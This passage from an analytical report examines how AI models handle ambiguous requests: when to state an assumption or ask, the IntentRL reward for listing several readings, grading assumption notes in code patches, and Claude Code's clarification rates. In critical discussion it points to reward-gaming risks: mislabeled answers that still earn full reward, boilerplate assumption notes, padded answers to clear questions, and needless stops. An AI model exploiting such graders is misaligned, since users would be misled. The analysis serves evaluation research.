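In the carryforward case, *p* is 0.7. Suppose *k* is 0.2, and that a user notices a wrong year 20% of the time when the answer is only a number and 90% of the time when it also names the year. Giving only the number is then worth 0.748, and stating the year with it is worth 0.916. Under the cost rule, asking first is better than giving only the number if a question costs less than 0.252, but it is better than stating the year only if a question costs less than 0.084.

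By the same formula, stating an assumption works best when the work is easy to redo (*k* is small), when one reading is much more likely than the others (*p* is close to 1), or when nobody is available to answer a question. At *p* = 0.95, asking is better only if the penalty for a question is below 0.014. But if the user can't undo the result, *k* is 1 or more, and noticing the mistake doesn't help.

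Because the table covers only two years, the model can also give both amounts, each labeled with its year. The user reads one more line but gets the right figure whichever year they meant.

### Rewarding a list of readings

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to answer with its assumptions stated. Their method, IntentRL, has the model reason about what the user might mean and then list up to five readings, each with its own answer. For the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the IntentRL format gives one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. ASQA's long answers also cover several readings but merge them into one text.

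The answer key holds every valid answer. A program pairs the model's answers with those in the key, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. For database queries, the similarity is 1 if two queries return the same results and 0 otherwise. For answers in words, it is the word overlap. The reward then depends on whether the key has one answer or several:

$$R_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{\text{total similarity}}{\text{answers in the key}} \qquad R_{\text{clear}} = \frac{\text{total similarity}}{\text{answers given}}$$

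The first formula is recall and the second is precision. The table applies them to the carryforward question and to a version that specifies the end of 2019.

| Response | No year given | End of 2019 specified |
|---|---|---|
| 73,260 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The 2018 amount | 1/2 | 0 |
| Both amounts | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both amounts and 131,028 | 1 | 1/3 |
| "Which year do you mean?" | 0 | 0 |

Training therefore favors giving both amounts when the user hasn't named a year. The checker still scores a single response, so training doesn't need a simulated user, but it does need an answer key with several answers per question. PACIFIC, the source of the carryforward question, stores only the answer the user wanted, so it can't be used for this training.

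Precision also stops the model from hedging when it is unsure of a fact. If its two best guesses at a clear question have probabilities p₁ and p₂, listing both earns an average reward of (p₁ + p₂)/2, which can't exceed the p₁ for giving the better guess alone. A fixed reward for abstaining can exceed p₁. On ambiguous questions, however, a spurious extra answer doesn't lower the reward, as the 131,028 row shows.

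### What IntentRL learned

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B Instruct separately on Abg-CoQA and on Ambrosia, a set of questions about databases. Most training questions in both datasets are clear, so they repeated the ambiguous ones until there were three for every clear one. For Abg-CoQA, a language model judged whether answers matched the answer key.

| Dataset | System | Gave every valid answer, ambiguous questions | Included the right answer, clear questions | Share of answers that were right, clear questions |
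|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | Prompt only | 45.5% | 77.7% | 40.6% |
| Abg-CoQA | Supervised fine-tuning | 20.3% | 77.6% | 70.6% |
| Abg-CoQA | IntentRL | 61.0% | 90.9% | 40.7% |
| Abg-CoQA | IntentRL, no repeated questions | 15.5% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Ambrosia | Prompt only | 3.8% | 22.0% | 18.8% |
| Ambrosia | GPT-5.4, prompt only, high reasoning effort | 16.0% | 82.2% | 53.8% |
| Ambrosia | Supervised fine-tuning | 58.8% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
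| Ambrosia | IntentRL | 74.1% | 88.7% | 74.7% |
| Ambrosia | IntentRL, no repeated questions | 9.2% | 84.5% | 81.7% |

GPT-5.4 could write the queries, since it included the right one for 82% of clear questions, but it rarely covered every reading of an ambiguous question. On AmbiQT, a database benchmark IntentRL hadn't trained on, IntentRL found every valid answer for 49.1% of the questions, compared with 9.1% for the fine-tuned model and 38.2% for a prompted Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. IntentRL's scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge stayed about the same.

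The result on clear Abg-CoQA questions was weak, at 40.7%, no better than before training. Given how often the right answer was on the list, the model must have offered at least two answers per clear question on average. Saparina and Lapata argue that listing too many readings is safer than silently choosing a wrong one. That may be true of a medical question, but a user who asked something clear has to work out why there are two answers.

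The repeated questions probably explain much of this. Suppose the model assigns probability *q* to a question being ambiguous, with two valid answers, and that its first answer is right if the question is clear. One answer scores 1 − *q*/2 on average and two answers score (1 + *q*)/2, so listing two scores higher when *q* is above 1/2. If the model can't tell from the wording whether a question is ambiguous, its best estimate of *q* is the share of ambiguous questions in training. That share is 75% with repetition, so the model should list two answers, but only about 11% (741 of 6,468) in the original Abg-CoQA data, so there it should give one. The trained models behaved much like this, and a share between these two might have worked better on clear questions.

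When sampled repeatedly, the untrained model kept giving answers based on the same reading. Ten separate answers to each Ambrosia question never included every valid answer, and on Abg-CoQA they did so for only 18.7% of ambiguous questions. This is a problem for methods that detect ambiguity by checking how much sampled answers differ, including the one Li and colleagues suggest as a replacement for CIGAsk's labels.

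Saparina and Lapata also compared listing answers with asking a clarifying question. They had IntentRL write a question, simulated every reply a user might give and collected the final answers. These included every valid answer for 55.3% of ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions and 63.4% of those in Ambrosia, lower rates than when the model listed the answers directly. But they hadn't trained the model to ask, the score doesn't count the effort of reading a list, and they didn't test the two responses with people, so the comparison is weak evidence of which one users would prefer.

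### Whether the stated reading is true

IntentRL's reward depends only on the answers, not on how they are labeled. A response that wrongly labeled 73,260 as the 2018 amount and the other figure as the 2019 amount would receive the full reward and mislead every user who trusted the labels.

The labels were mostly sound. Saparina and Lapata asked three people to judge, for 30 ambiguous questions from each dataset, whether each stated reading fitted its answer. The judges said yes 90.0% of the time for Abg-CoQA and 91.7% for Ambrosia, and all three agreed on over 80% of the pairs. They judged only the fit, so a wrong answer with a matching explanation counted as a success. This is reasonable because users can reject an answer more easily when they see the reading behind it.

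Some lists were less useful than one would expect from the percentages. For the film request, the model listed five readings, but four were the same reading written in slightly different code. A program can remove such duplicates by running the queries and comparing the results.

### Why code is harder to grade

A database query is short, so a model can write one for each reading of an ambiguous request. A patch to a large program normally implements a single reading, and the tests check only the code, not the message that comes with it.

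Suppose an agent is told to "sort the array" and sorts it in ascending order, adding the note "I assumed ascending order." The patch gets the same score with or without the note, and a length penalty would favor leaving it out.

A developer could grade the note by writing a separate set of tests for each reading. A judge model would decide which reading the note describes, and the program would run the tests for that reading. A patch that did what its note claimed would score 1 if the user meant that reading and 1 − *k* if they didn't, to allow for the correction. A patch without a note would have to pass the tests for the reading the user meant.

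With *k* = 0.2 and a 70% chance that the user wants ascending order, a correct ascending patch scores an average of 0.94 with the note and 0.70 without it. A descending patch with a note averages 0.86, so the agent still has a reason to choose the more likely reading. This grading assumes the user reads every note. A task with several gaps also needs many sets of tests, although a checker might test the parts separately if the choices don't affect each other.

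### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec usually favors stating an assumption when the doubt is small. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells the model to look for missing information in the context, in files or on the web before asking, and to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. A trivial question may work better as a stated assumption that the user can correct. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the Spec but don't mention this advice in the list of changes.

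The advice is a *guideline*, the Spec's weakest kind of rule, which the context of a conversation can override. Two stricter rules also apply. First, the model must limit side effects, especially irreversible ones, and users and developers can't override this. Second, it must not withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, unless someone with the authority explicitly instructs otherwise. A silent assumption that changes an important result could therefore break the second rule as well as the guideline.

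How well OpenAI's models follow these rules is less clear. Later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Spec. Those tests cover text conversations but not yet agents, whose assumptions can do the most damage.

Anthropic describes a similar balance for agents. An agent that stops to ask every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful, but it may misread what the user wanted if it never asks. It should look up the facts it can find and ask the user about preferences or intent.

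The product also affects when a user sees an assumption. *Claude Code*, an entry in the AI Agent Index's public catalog of agents, describes a plan mode in which Anthropic's coding agent works much like a chatbot, and an automatic mode in which it takes many steps without approval. In plan mode, a user can correct an assumption before the agent edits anything, while a user in automatic mode may not see it until the final message.

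### How often a deployed agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in real use, Claude Code asked for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor that summarized the study, reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

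Between 13% and 48% of these stops were for clarifying questions in the sense used here. Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13%. The most common reason, at 35%, was offering a choice between approaches, which sometimes settles what the user wants and sometimes only how to build it. Other reasons included gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%), obtaining credentials or access (12%), and getting approval (11%).

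Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and sees the pattern as a sign that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the rates. Claude also classified the sessions. The study only counts stops, so it doesn't show how often the agent made an assumption and carried on, or whether it mentioned the assumption afterwards.

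### Notes that nobody reads or that come too late

Stated assumptions can turn into boilerplate. If training rewarded any mention of an assumption, a model could add the same sentence to every answer. IntentRL shows a mild form of this problem. It sometimes gave "The question is ambiguous" as an interpretation and "Unknown" as the answer, having learned from training examples in which "Unknown" was valid. A grader should therefore credit a stated assumption only if it names a choice that changes the result, such as "assuming the end of 2019" rather than "assuming the table is accurate".

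A note also leaves the user responsible for finding any mistake. That is fair when the user can check the assumption at a glance, but less so when the agent could have found the answer itself. In the online shop example, an agent could write, "I assumed that timed-out payments had failed," and leave the owner to find out whether they had, when the agent could have checked the shop's records.

The ratings in *Is That Clear?* suggest that users may not notice a wrong assumption either. If they caught a wrong year only half the time, instead of the 90% assumed earlier, answering with the assumption stated would be worth 0.82, and asking would be better whenever the penalty for a question was less than 0.18.

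Some users of coding agents watch the agent as it works. Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users were more likely to let it work without approving each step. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. But people can interrupt because of anything they see on the screen, so this isn't evidence that they read the assumptions in a final report.

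A note stating an assumption comes too late if the agent has already taken an irreversible action, even if the user reads the note carefully. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but a long task involves many actions. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of 100-action tasks would include at least one irreversible action. The real share is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work.

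For these actions, the model has to state its assumptions before it acts. In one Model Spec example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters. The recommended reply offers to archive the emails instead and to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. In another, the user tells the assistant to book a whole business trip to London. The assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, and asks once for approval before booking anything. Asking before each booking would give the user more chances to catch a mistake, but OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial steps may get used to confirming everything.
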